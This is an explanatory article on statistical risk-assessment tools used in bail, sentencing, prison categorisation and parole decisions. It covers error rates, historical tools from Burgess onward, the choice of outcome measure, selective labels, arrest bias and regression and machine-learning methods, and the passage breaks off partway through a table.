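# Risk-Assessment Algorithms in Criminal Justice: How Statistical Scores Guide Detention and Custody Decisions

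## What a risk score is and which decisions it informs

A risk score is a number, computed from facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a stated outcome within a stated time. In criminal justice, the outcome is usually a new offence or a missed court date, and the facts include age, previous convictions, drug use and employment. A score might estimate a 30% chance that a man leaving prison will reoffend within two years. Most scores use simple arithmetic, either a short points scale that a clerk could add up by hand or a regression formula, which is a weighted sum with weights derived from past cases.

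Officials consult risk scores before they detain, sentence or release people. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) lists bail, sentencing, parole, probation conditions and the placement of prisoners among the decisions that scores inform in the United States. A police officer, judge, prison manager or parole board makes the decision, and may give the score a great deal of weight or very little. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) counts these tools among the uses of AI with the greatest risks to equity, because they are used where human judgement has traditionally had its gravest consequences.

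### From the police station to supervision

Suppose the police in an English town arrest Daniel, who is 24, for burglary. He has two earlier convictions and has been to prison once, at 22.

Once the police charge a suspect, a custody officer (the officer responsible for people held at the station) either bails him or keeps him in a cell until the next court sitting. The decision affects a day or two of his liberty, perhaps a weekend.

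Daniel then goes before magistrates, who choose between bail, often with conditions such as a curfew, and remand, which means waiting for trial in prison. American judges face the same choice, called pretrial release or detention, but may also set bail at an amount the defendant cannot afford. Daniel has not yet been convicted of this burglary, which is why Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann (2025), in *Smart Justice?*, call this one of the most sensitive points in the system for the right to liberty and the presumption of innocence. A mistaken remand can do lasting harm. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, a guide to the American tools, notes that a person may lose a job while in jail and that detention may make a conviction more likely. A mistaken release can harm other people, for example if Daniel commits a burglary while on bail.

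If Daniel pleads guilty, the court decides whether he goes to prison and for how long, and a probation officer's report may include a risk score. Months or years of his freedom now depend on the decision, but the court also has a quite different consideration to weigh against the prediction, which is how much punishment the burglary deserves.

In prison, staff give him a security category, from A (the tightest) to D (open prisons). According to Prison Reform Trust's *Categorisation*, a guide for prisoners, they weigh how likely he is to escape, what harm he might do if he escaped, and how he behaves inside, and they should pick the lowest category that can manage those risks. A higher category brings more checks and less freedom. The *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2025), from the prison and probation service of England and Wales (HMPPS), requires staff to refer to the Offender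 Assessment System (OASys), the main probation assessment there, whenever they reconsider a category.

Most people on ordinary fixed sentences in England leave prison automatically, so suppose that Daniel's sentence requires a parole board to approve his release. The board decides whether he can safely serve the rest of his sentence outside prison. If it overestimates his risk, he may spend years longer in prison than he needed to. After release, a probation officer supervises him and decides how often he reports and which programmes he attends, within conditions set by the board or the prison service. Breaching those conditions can send him back to prison.

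### Two ways of being wrong

At each of these stages, the official can err by holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble or by releasing someone who would not. A table with four cells counts the two errors separately. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend. It flags 400 as high risk, of whom 200 reoffend and 200 do not. Of the 600 it does not flag, 100 reoffend and 500 do not.

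| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that reoffends, 300 of 1,000, or 30%, and does not depend on the tool. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, 200 of 700, or 29%. The *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag, 100 of 300, or 33%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, 200 of 400, or 50%.

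The 200 people who were flagged but did not reoffend make up 29% of everyone who did not reoffend and 50% of everyone flagged. Much of the argument about risk scores comes from dividing by different totals. If Daniel knows only that the tool flagged him, the 50% figure is the relevant one, because half of the people with his label reoffend. A parole board worried about public safety may focus more on the 100 reoffenders the tool missed.

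Positive predictive value also falls with the base rate, even if the tool gets no worse at distinguishing people who will reoffend from those who won't. If both error rates stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 people reoffend, the tool correctly flags about 67 of them and wrongly flags about 257 of the other 900. Of the 324 people flagged, 21% reoffend.

This matters most for violence, which is rarer than reoffending in general. A summary of recent research by Palo Alto University reports a mean positive predictive value of 41% for tools that predict violent offending, meaning that, on average, fewer than half of the people classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Low-risk labels were right 91% of the time, but how impressive that is also depends on the base rate. If one person in ten in a group offends violently, calling everyone low risk would be right 90% of the time.

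### Judgement, checklist and formula

The oldest way to assess Daniel is unaided judgement, in which an experienced person reads the file, perhaps talks to him, and forms an opinion. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, an article on clinical practice, points out that such an opinion may well have a structure, but that the structure varies from clinician to clinician and even from patient to patient. The method is quick and adapts to the individual case, but it is hard to check why one man was judged dangerous and another was not.

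An actuarial tool removes that latitude. Its developers choose items that were associated with the outcome in past cases, fix the weight of each item in advance and write strict rules for coding it. The assessor adds up the item scores and looks up the total in a table of past results. As *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?* explains, a statistical association with the outcome is enough to include an item, even if no theory accounts for it.

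Structured professional judgement also uses a list of factors with known links to offending, but no formula. The assessor must consider the listed factors, but decides how to weigh them and settles on a rating such as low, moderate or high. *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* names the HCR-20, a 20-item guide to assessing violence, as the leading example. The Palo Alto summary reports no significant difference in accuracy between structured judgement and formula-based scoring.

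The factors used to assess risk can be static, such as Daniel's criminal record, which cannot improve during a sentence, or dynamic, such as drug use or housing, which can change. Both kinds can go into an actuarial formula or a structured judgement, but a prisoner can do nothing during his sentence to lower a score based only on static factors.

### Burgess's parole tables

The first actuarial tool that officials used for parole came out of a scandal. In 1926 prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden, and the police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission, and for its report the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess reviewed the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons.

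Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, describes how Burgess sorted men by 21 items, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. For each item, Burgess compared every subgroup's rate of parole violation with the overall rate. A man got one point for each item on which his subgroup's rate was below the overall rate, so a high total suggested a lower risk of violation. Burgess then calculated what share of the men in each range of totals had violated parole. His 1928 table covers 1,000 men.

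| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Some of the items now look very odd, such as "mental age" and "social type", which had labels like hobo and ne'er-do-well. Almost every item dated from around the time of sentencing, and the one exception Stevenson and Cox identify is a man's punishment record in prison. They conclude that Burgess's tool ranked men by a fixed propensity to crime, an idea they trace to the eugenic thinking of the period. They add that these origins do not automatically condemn risk scores today. Illinois began using the tool in 1933, and no other state used one until the 1960s.

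The tables also went out of date. Schuessler reports that 1,108 men whom Illinois paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, by about 13% on average.

### Meehl and the case for formulas

Burgess had also compared his tally with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, and the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to the passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, two psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, compared with 76% for the tally. They were right about 30% and 51% of the men they expected to fail, compared with 69% for the tally. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the tally's figures as 86% and 51% instead.

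Both pairs of figures follow from Burgess's table, using different cut-offs. If the tally predicts failure for everyone below seven points, it flags 110 men and is right about 69% of them, but misses 209 of the 285 violators. With a cut-off of ten, it flags 397 men, is right about 51% of them, and misses only 83 violators. So whether the tally beat the psychiatrists at predicting success or at predicting failure depends on the cut-off. The psychiatrists had a further advantage because they could classify hard cases as doubtful, while the tally covered everyone.

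Meehl's evidence went beyond Burgess. He found 16 to 20 comparisons, about schooling and mental illness as well as crime, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician was more accurate in 8, although in most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used.

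Recht explains this by considering everyone whose file shows the same recorded facts, of whom, say, 30 in 100 reoffended. If the future resembles the past, and forecasters are judged by how often they are right on average, nobody who sees only those facts can do better than a rule based on that 30% rate. A person can beat the rule only by knowing something the record leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays in ten but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice the broken leg, but he wanted someone to count how often predictions based on such observations turned out to be right.

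The evidence that tools predict offending in particular better than unstructured judgement used to be weaker than many believed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that none of the earlier systematic reviews had compared the two directly, and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious methodological flaws. Better evidence now supports the claim. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 direct comparisons with 45,673 judgements and found that the tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and any offending better than unaided judgement did.

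### The Salient Factor Score and the turn to needs

In the early 1970s, the United States Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave early, introduced its own actuarial tool, the Salient Factor Score. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, describe how they built it from the records of 902 people who left federal prisons in 1970. They kept Burgess's simple addition because more elaborate formulas tended to lose their advantage on new cases and a simple sum leaves less room for clerical error. They rejected some predictive items, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them against an individual seemed unethical.

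Nine items remained, worth 0 to 11 points in total, and a high total was again good. If Daniel were American, he would get one point for having one or two prior convictions and another for one or two prior spells in custody (having none would earn two points in each case). He would get four more because he first went to prison at 18 or older, his offence was not car theft, he had never had parole revoked and he had no history of hard drugs. He would get nothing for the last three items if he left school early, had worked less than six months of the past two years and did not plan to live with a wife or children. His total would then be 6.

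The Board called a score of 6 to 8 points "good". In the samples that Hoffman and Beck used to check the tool, 79% of people in that band went two years without a new sentence of 60 days or more, a return to prison for breaking parole rules, or an outstanding warrant for absconding. Even in the lowest band, "poor", 55% did. Hoffman and Beck compared the score to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella but doesn't tell them for certain whether it will rain that day.

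The Board used a grid that combined the four bands with six levels of offence severity, and each cell gave a customary range of time to serve. Examiners could go outside the range if they explained why and another examiner agreed. They could also override the score in writing if they thought it was substantially wrong, which let them account for a decisive fact the score had missed, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

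Only two of the nine items, a school certificate and a plan to live with family, could improve while a person was in prison. Ferris Laune, Illinois's first prison actuary, had already argued in 1936 that parole prediction should measure attitudes, which change, instead of fixed external facts. According to HM Inspectorate of Probation, which covers England and Wales, dynamic factors (those that can change) came into general use in the 1990s and 2000s. By then officials wanted help planning a sentence as well as a forecast. OASys, for example, scores eight needs linked to offending: accommodation; education, training and employment; relationships; lifestyle; drug misuse; alcohol misuse; thinking and behaviour; and attitudes. The newest tools add a plan for meeting those needs and regular reviews of progress. Under this type of assessment, Daniel's rating can fall if he finds work and a settled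 address, and can rise again if he loses them.

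## What the score predicts: arrest, conviction, return to prison or a missed court date

If Daniel leaves prison with a 30% risk of "reoffending", the figure could refer to a new arrest, a new conviction or a return to prison. A tool's developers choose one of these outcomes, look it up in the records of past cases and fit the tool to it. Their choice can make the score several times higher or lower, even if the people and their behaviour stay the same.

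### Four outcomes and their base rates

The table gives recent base rates for the main outcomes. The probation figures come from the New Jersey Judiciary's *2025 Probation Recidivism Annual Report* (2025), which follows 8,890 people who began probation in 2021. The national average for people leaving state prisons comes from the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), which compiles the states' own figures. The pretrial figures come from a New Jersey Judiciary report on the state's bail reforms.

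| Outcome | Group | Time window | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | New Jersey probationers | 3 years | 43% |
| New conviction | New Jersey probationers | 3 years | 19% |
| New custodial sentence | New Jersey probationers | 3 years | 4% |
| Return to prison for any reason | People leaving US state prisons | 3 years in most states | 28% |
| New charge for an indictable (more serious) offence | New Jersey defendants released before trial, 2023 | Until the case ends, up to 22 months | 17.6% |
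| Missed court date | New Jersey defendants released before trial, 2023 | Until the case ends, up to 22 months | Under 10% |

All three rows cover the same probationers. A well-calibrated tool would give them an average score of 43% if it predicted arrest, 19% for conviction and 4% for custody. A probationer with a score of 30% would therefore be below average in risk if the tool predicted arrest, but above average if it predicted conviction.

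"Return to prison" also varies in meaning. The CSG Justice Center found that 36 states count any return to state prison within three years. Oregon's 12% rate includes only returns for a new felony, while Pennsylvania's 47% rate includes people who were arrested but did not return to prison. Some tools, such as the Salient Factor Score, count several outcomes as the same failure.

Missed court dates, usually called failures to appear, matter mainly before trial. New Jersey's judges use the Public Safety Assessment, a points scale that scores the risk of missing court separately from the risk of new criminal activity and adds a flag for violence.

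The length of the follow-up period matters as much as the event being predicted. The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* tracked people who left custody or received a caution or non-custodial conviction in England and Wales in 2016/17. The table shows the share of adults who had reoffended by each point in the follow-up period, for all adults and for those whose original offence was robbery or fraud.

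| Follow-up | All adults | Robbery | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.7% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 year | 28.6% | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| 7 years | 52.0% | 72.6% | 37.5% |

People with a robbery conviction look safer than average over three months but much more dangerous over seven years. A tool fitted to the shortest follow-up window might therefore subtract points for robbery. The Ministry of Justice warns that short windows over-represent prolific offenders and depend heavily on how quickly police and courts work. Data from long windows are old by the time anyone can use them.

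In pretrial work, the follow-up period can vary between defendants. New Jersey follows each defendant until the case ends or until 31 October of the following year, so people whose cases take longer have more time in which they could face a new charge. The share of defendants charged with an indictable offence while on release rose from under 14% in 2019 to just over 20% in 2020, and the New Jersey Judiciary attributes part of the rise to longer waits for trial.

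### Proven reoffending in England and Wales

The official reoffending measure for England and Wales, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026), addresses some of these problems by setting both the event that counts and the period in which it must occur.

The Ministry's cohort is everyone who left custody, received a non-custodial conviction or accepted a caution (a formal warning for an admitted offence) in a given three-month period. Anyone who qualifies more than once is counted only once. The Ministry follows each person for one year from their release, conviction or caution, then waits another six months to give the courts time to deal with offences committed during that year.

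Suppose Daniel finished his first prison sentence on 1 August 2024. If he committed a burglary on 1 July 2025 and a court convicted him that December, he counts as a proven reoffender. If the court didn't convict him until March 2026, he doesn't count, because the waiting period ended on 1 February. A burglary in September 2025 falls outside the follow-up year, so it doesn't count however quickly the court convicts him.

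The offence must also lead to a conviction or caution. Breaches of court orders and offences committed outside England and Wales do not count. Because the data come from the Police National Computer, they largely miss minor offences such as television licence evasion and may miss offences that other bodies prosecute, such as benefit fraud.

The Ministry of Justice's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) reports a proven reoffending rate of 29.9% for the whole cohort of about 87,000 people and 40.6% for adults leaving custody. The custody rate had fallen from 44.0% a quarter earlier, which the Ministry attributes to an early-release scheme that put more people with long sentences into the group. Among adults who had served sentences of a year or more, 22.9% reoffended, compared with 68.2% of those with shorter sentences. A tool calibrated on one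 quarter's releases could therefore misestimate the next quarter's reoffending rate, even if people's behaviour did not change.

Court backlogs also lower the measured rate by pushing some convictions past the six-month limit. The rate rises again when courts speed up.

In January 2026 the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, delivered a report on measuring recidivism (reoffending) from incidents recorded by the police. Its existing method uses data from the justice system. According to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Recidive onderzoek* (2026), a briefing note for the responsible minister, the police data gave slightly higher rates for adults throughout the five years measured. For juveniles they gave a lower rate after one year, which is unexpected if police records are supposed to capture more reoffending. The police data also lacked court decisions, so suspects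 who were later acquitted still counted as reoffenders. The ministry saw the police data as a useful addition, especially for young people, but postponed a decision on using them until the centre had done more work on their reliability.

### Errors in the record

Each of these outcomes is an official's record, which can differ from what the person did. The largest gap is undetected crime. Police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while a survey of victims put the number of crimes at 9.6 million. Police also do not identify a culprit for every offence they record. The Ministry of Justice cites a 2003 survey in which about one person in ten aged 10 to 65 admitted an offence in the past year, equivalent to 3.8 million people. The ministry's own reoffending measure covered about 629,000 offenders in 2005/06, whom it calls a small and probably unrepresentative sample of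 everyone who offends. In the data used to build a tool, a burglar who keeps offending without being caught has the same record as one who has stopped.

A developer who used only one state's records would also miss arrests in other states. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) found that police arrested 71% of the prisoners within five years, and that 11% had an arrest in a state other than the one that released them.

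Arrests partly reflect where police patrol and what they look for, especially arrests for drug possession, which seldom has a victim to report it. Drug offences were the most serious new charge for 23% of rearrested New Jersey probationers.

An arrest may also not lead to a conviction. Of about 3,800 rearrested probationers, some 2,100 had no conviction by the end of the three years. Prosecutors will have dropped some of those cases and courts will have acquitted some defendants, but other cases were probably still pending. In the state's pretrial data, courts had finished fewer than half of the 2023 cases by the cut-off date. Delay may help explain why the conviction rate fell from 27% for people who began probation in 2018 to 19% for the 2021 group, although the rearrest rate hardly changed. The 2021 group was half the size, so it may also have contained different kinds of cases.

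When a New Jersey court expunges a case, the case disappears from the data. The New Jersey Judiciary notes that people with expunged low-level cases were generally at lower risk of rearrest, so defendants as a whole look somewhat riskier in the remaining data than they were.

Many returns to prison involve no new crime. In England and Wales, people released on licence (under supervision) can be recalled to prison for breaching its conditions, and there were a record 52,716 recalls in the year to June 2026 (Thompson and Jones, 2026, *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding*). A recall can have more than one reason. Between January and March, about 73% involved non-compliance, 38% a failure to keep in touch, 24% a failure to live where required, and only 22% a charge for a further offence, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender Management Statistics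 Bulletin, England and Wales Quarterly* (2026). A decade ago, about 45% involved a further charge, according to the prison charity Pact. Since then, recall rules have changed and early release has put more people on licence, so a tool trained on recalls would partly be predicting government policy.

The pattern in New Jersey is similar. Janoski (2026) reports state figures for people who left prison in 2021. Within three years, 6% had gone back after a new conviction and about a quarter for violating parole or probation. A count of all returns can also include returns for old offences. If a court jails Daniel in October for a theft he committed before his first sentence, he returns to prison without having reoffended since his release. The English measure avoids this error because it counts only offences committed within the follow-up year.

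A missed court date can be recorded the same way whether the defendant fled the state or could not get time off work. In New Jersey, court appearance rates were between 89% and 91% before the pandemic and rose above 97% in 2020, when many defendants could attend by phone or video. The New Jersey Judiciary partly attributes the rise to remote hearings. If that is right, many defendants had missed court because they had difficulty getting there. Reminders or bus fare might prevent such absences, and detention would not be needed.

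### Selective labels

Even a perfect record of crime would not show whether a defendant whom a judge detained until trial would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this gap *selective labels*.

Suppose 200 defendants have the same age, record and charge, so a tool gives them all the same score. A judge releases the 100 who seem steadier in court, perhaps because relatives came to support them, and detains the other 100. Police later arrest 20 of those released. The developers know the outcomes only for the released group, so their tool scores all 200 at 20%.

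If 50 of the detained defendants would have been arrested too, the true rate for the 200 is 35%, and the tool greatly underestimates the risk for the people this judge used to detain. If the judge misread them and only 10 would have been arrested, the true rate is 15%. The records are consistent with both rates. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anything from 10%, if none of the detained would have been arrested, to 60%, if all of them would. Testing the tool on another batch of released defendants doesn't help, because that test would leave out the same sort of people.

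The gap in outcome data gets worse as judges detain more people and rely more on facts outside the record, such as whether relatives are in the courtroom. Burgess's tables had the same gap because they described only men whom a board had already chosen to parole. The gap is much smaller for English prisoners who are released automatically at a fixed point in their sentence, since nearly all of them eventually have an outcome. For pretrial decisions, some researchers fill part of the gap by comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

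### Whether arrests make the target biased

Critics argue that a tool trained on arrests gives higher scores to people in heavily policed areas even when they are no more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have 1,000 people on probation, of whom 300 commit an offence. Police arrest 150 of the offenders in the district they patrol heavily and 75 in the other. A tool that predicts arrest accurately will give people in the first district an average score of 15% and people in the second 7.5%, although they offend equally often. The tool will also look well calibrated when checked against later arrests, because those arrests reflect the same difference in policing.

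A common proposal is to predict convictions instead of arrests, since a conviction requires a guilty plea or proof in court. In the New Jersey probation figures, police rearrested 49% of Black probationers and 38% of white ones, but courts convicted about 19% of each group. A tool trained on those arrests would learn from data with an 11-point racial gap that is absent from the convictions.

About 39% of rearrested Black probationers were convicted within the three years, compared with about 50% of rearrested white probationers. Police may have arrested Black probationers on weaker evidence, but the gap could also arise if their cases took longer or involved different offences. The New Jersey Judiciary does not separate these explanations.

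Convictions also can't correct for offenders whom police never caught. If courts in the two imaginary districts convicted everyone arrested, the conviction rates would still be 15% and 7.5%. Using convictions instead of arrests filters out arrests that do not stand up in court, but does much less to correct for uneven patrols.

Restricting the outcome to violent offences is meant to reduce the effect of where police patrol, because violence usually has a victim or witness who can call the police wherever officers are. This is plausible, but testing it would require violent arrests broken down by race, which the New Jersey figures do not provide. The restriction also lowers the base rate, which reduces a tool's positive predictive value. A violent offence was the most serious new charge for only about 9% of the probationers, compared with 43% who had any new arrest.

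## How a score is computed: point scales, regression and machine learning

Once developers have chosen an outcome and gathered past cases, they need a rule that turns facts about a new person into a number. Burgess added up points, and many tools still do. Others use a regression formula, and a few agencies have tried machine learning, in which a computer searches the records for patterns that nobody specified in advance.

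### Adding up points: the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which New Jersey's judges use before trial, is a point scale. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool. The researchers looked for the factors that best predicted three outcomes on pretrial release: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. They chose nine and added two items that combine them. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

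| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger (combined item) | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind (combined item) | 1 | – | 1 |
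| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose police arrest Daniel, still 24, for the burglary in an American county that uses the PSA. One of his two earlier convictions was for a felony (a serious crime) and the other for a misdemeanour (a lesser one). Neither crime was violent. He is also awaiting trial for a theft and missed a hearing in that case last year.

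Daniel's risk of missing court totals 4 points, with 1 for the pending charge, 1 for having a conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. His risk of a new arrest totals 8, with 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour, 1 for the felony, 1 for the missed hearing and 2 for his earlier prison sentence. His risk of a violent arrest totals 2, with 1 for the pending charge and 1 for having a conviction. The PSA then converts each of the first two totals to a score from 1 to 6.

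| Scaled score | Points for missed court | Points for new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 |

Daniel therefore scores 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest. The violence total produces only a yes-or-no flag, which appears at four points. Daniel has fewer than four, so he is not flagged. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must report the three results separately and calculate them with software, because people make arithmetic mistakes.

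A pending charge, which no court has yet decided, adds the most points to the score for a new arrest, three times as many as a felony conviction. Hoffman and Beck excluded arrests without a conviction from the Salient Factor Score on ethical grounds, whereas the PSA assigns points according to how strongly each factor is linked to the outcome. If the prosecutor had dropped the theft case the day before police arrested Daniel for burglary, his total would be 5 and his scaled score 4.

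APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits scoring to adult records and excludes anything the defendant says about himself. Staff count convictions by charge, so one fight that led to three violent convictions adds the full 2 points. Some of the rules have odd results. If a 22-year-old misses a hearing and police arrest him on the warrant after he turns 23, his new-arrest score rises by 1 point for the missed hearing but falls by 2 for his age, a net drop of 1 point.

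Each jurisdiction also writes its own list of violent offences. The manual defines violence as causing or attempting physical injury by force, which an ordinary burglary does not involve. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that Multnomah County in Oregon nevertheless lists first-degree burglary. If Daniel faced that charge there, he would get 2 more points, bringing his total to 4 and triggering the violence flag. The county calculates the flag but does not show it to judges, because other places had found it unreliable.

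Because a scaled score is not a percentage, a court has to check what happened to earlier defendants with the same score to learn what it means. Lovins and Magnuson did this for 7,077 people in Multnomah County. About 35% of those who scored 4 for missing court missed it, and about 30% of those who scored 5 for a new arrest were jailed again on a new arrest. Between the lowest and highest scores, the rate of missed court rose from 14.5% to 43.2% and the rate of new arrest from 7.5% to 32.4%. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 10% of people with the lowest score missed court, compared with 51.5% of those with the highest. The same top score therefore corresponded to a higher rate of missed court in New Mexico than in Multnomah County.

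### Logistic regression and OGRS3

Logistic regression produces the percentage itself. Each fact about a person, *x*, has a weight, *b*, and the formula adds up the weighted facts:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The total, *z*, can be any number, positive or negative, so a second step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *p* is the estimated chance of the outcome and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a total of −2 gives 12% and a total of 2 gives 88%.

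In England and Wales, *OGRS 3* (Howard, Francis and colleagues, 2009) set out the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a formula of this type. OGRS3 estimates the chance of proven reoffending from static factors only: age, sex, type of offence and number of previous sanctions (convictions and cautions). The table works through Daniel's case using these four factors. Its weights are round numbers invented to keep the sums easy, and they differ from OGRS3's.

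| Item | Daniel | Illustrative weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (b₀) | – | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Male | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Aged 21 to 24 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Current offence is burglary | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Previous sanctions | 2 | 0.25 each | 0.5 |
| Total (z) | | | −0.4 |

A total of −0.4 gives Daniel a 40% chance of reoffending. A third previous sanction would raise it to 46%. For a 50-year-old woman whose age group and offence both have a weight of zero, a first previous sanction would raise the chance only from about 10% to about 12%. The same weight changes the two percentages by different amounts because it acts on the odds, which are the chance of reoffending divided by the chance of not reoffending. Each extra sanction multiplies the odds by about 1.28, and this changes the percentage most when it is near 50%.

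The real weights come from past cases. Suppose a trial set of weights gives a man a 40% chance and he did reoffend. The formula had then given the true outcome a probability of 0.4. If he did not reoffend, it had given the true outcome a probability of 0.6. Software multiplies these probabilities together for everyone in the data and adjusts the weights until the product is as large as it can be. In practice it adds logarithms, which comes to the same thing, and looks for the weights that maximise

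Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where *y* is 1 for a person who reoffended and 0 for a person who did not.

With weights fitted in this way, the average score equals the observed rate in the data used to fit them, both for the whole group and for every group that has its own yes-or-no item. For example, if burglary has its own item and 45% of the burglars in the data reoffended, their scores average 45%. This match is not guaranteed for combinations without their own item, such as burglars under 21, or for people convicted ten years later.

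Developers can also turn a regression into a point scale by dividing the weights by a common number and rounding. If they divided the weights in Daniel's score by 0.05, being male would be worth 4 points, his age 12, burglary 10 and each sanction 5, and his total would be 36. The developers of the OASys Violence Predictor, another English regression tool, simplified their regression to a 100-point scale.

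### Explainable boosting machines

A basic regression adds the same amount for a given fact whatever the other facts are. But drinking, for example, might matter more for people who have been violent before. A developer can add an item for that combination, but has to think of it first. Machine-learning methods look for such combinations automatically.

Many machine-learning methods start from decision trees. A tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a man is under 25 and, if so, whether he has a violent conviction, and gives everyone on the same branch the same score. A random forest builds hundreds of trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions. Philadelphia used one for probation cases from 2009 to 2017, and police in Durham used another, HART, from 2016 to 2021, as Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues recount in *Risk of Serious Violence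 of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025).

Boosting builds small trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by those before it. The result can be accurate but hard to inspect, because hundreds of trees may each mix several variables. An explainable boosting machine restricts every tree to one variable, or to one pair. All the trees for age then add up to a single curve, which an analyst can print and examine:

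z = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(violent offences) + … + f₁₂(age, violent offences)

The last term, for a pair of variables, appears only where the software finds that the combination matters. The step from *z* to a percentage is the same as in logistic regression. The main difference is that each *f* can take whatever shape fits the data, so risk can fall steeply between ages 20 and 30 and then level off. If a curve has an implausible bump, the analyst can flatten it by hand.

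### The Ministry of Justice's study of serious violence

In 2021 the then Prime Minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether better data sharing between police and probation could improve predictions of serious violence by people on probation. Setchi and colleagues at the Ministry studied 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and one full OASys assessment by 1 January 2015. About 91% were men. The outcome was a conviction over the next nine years for serious non-sexual violence, such as murder, wounding or arson that endangers life. The rate was 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women.

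The researchers excluded people who died, people whom the state deported, and people who spent 90% or more of the nine years in custody. The custody rule would exclude a man who killed someone in March 2015 and stayed in prison from then on, even though the models were supposed to learn from cases like his.

The researchers drew more than 1,500 variables from six sources: two probation systems, the prison system, the Police National Computer and the records of two police forces. They cut these to 142 and then compared models of different sizes. Models with about 40 variables gave the best performance for the fewest items. The researchers fitted separate models for men and women because a single model worked worst for women.

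They compared logistic regression, explainable boosting and XGBoost, a popular boosting method without the one-variable restriction. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value as the cut-off falls and the model catches more future offenders. Random guessing scores the base rate, 0.045 for men, and a perfect model scores 1. With 40 variables, logistic regression scored 0.137 for men, explainable boosting 0.139 and XGBoost 0.140.

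The next table shows how the explainable boosting models performed on people whose records were not used to build them. The cut-offs were matched to those of the Ministry's current tool for serious violence.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.5% | 1.9% |
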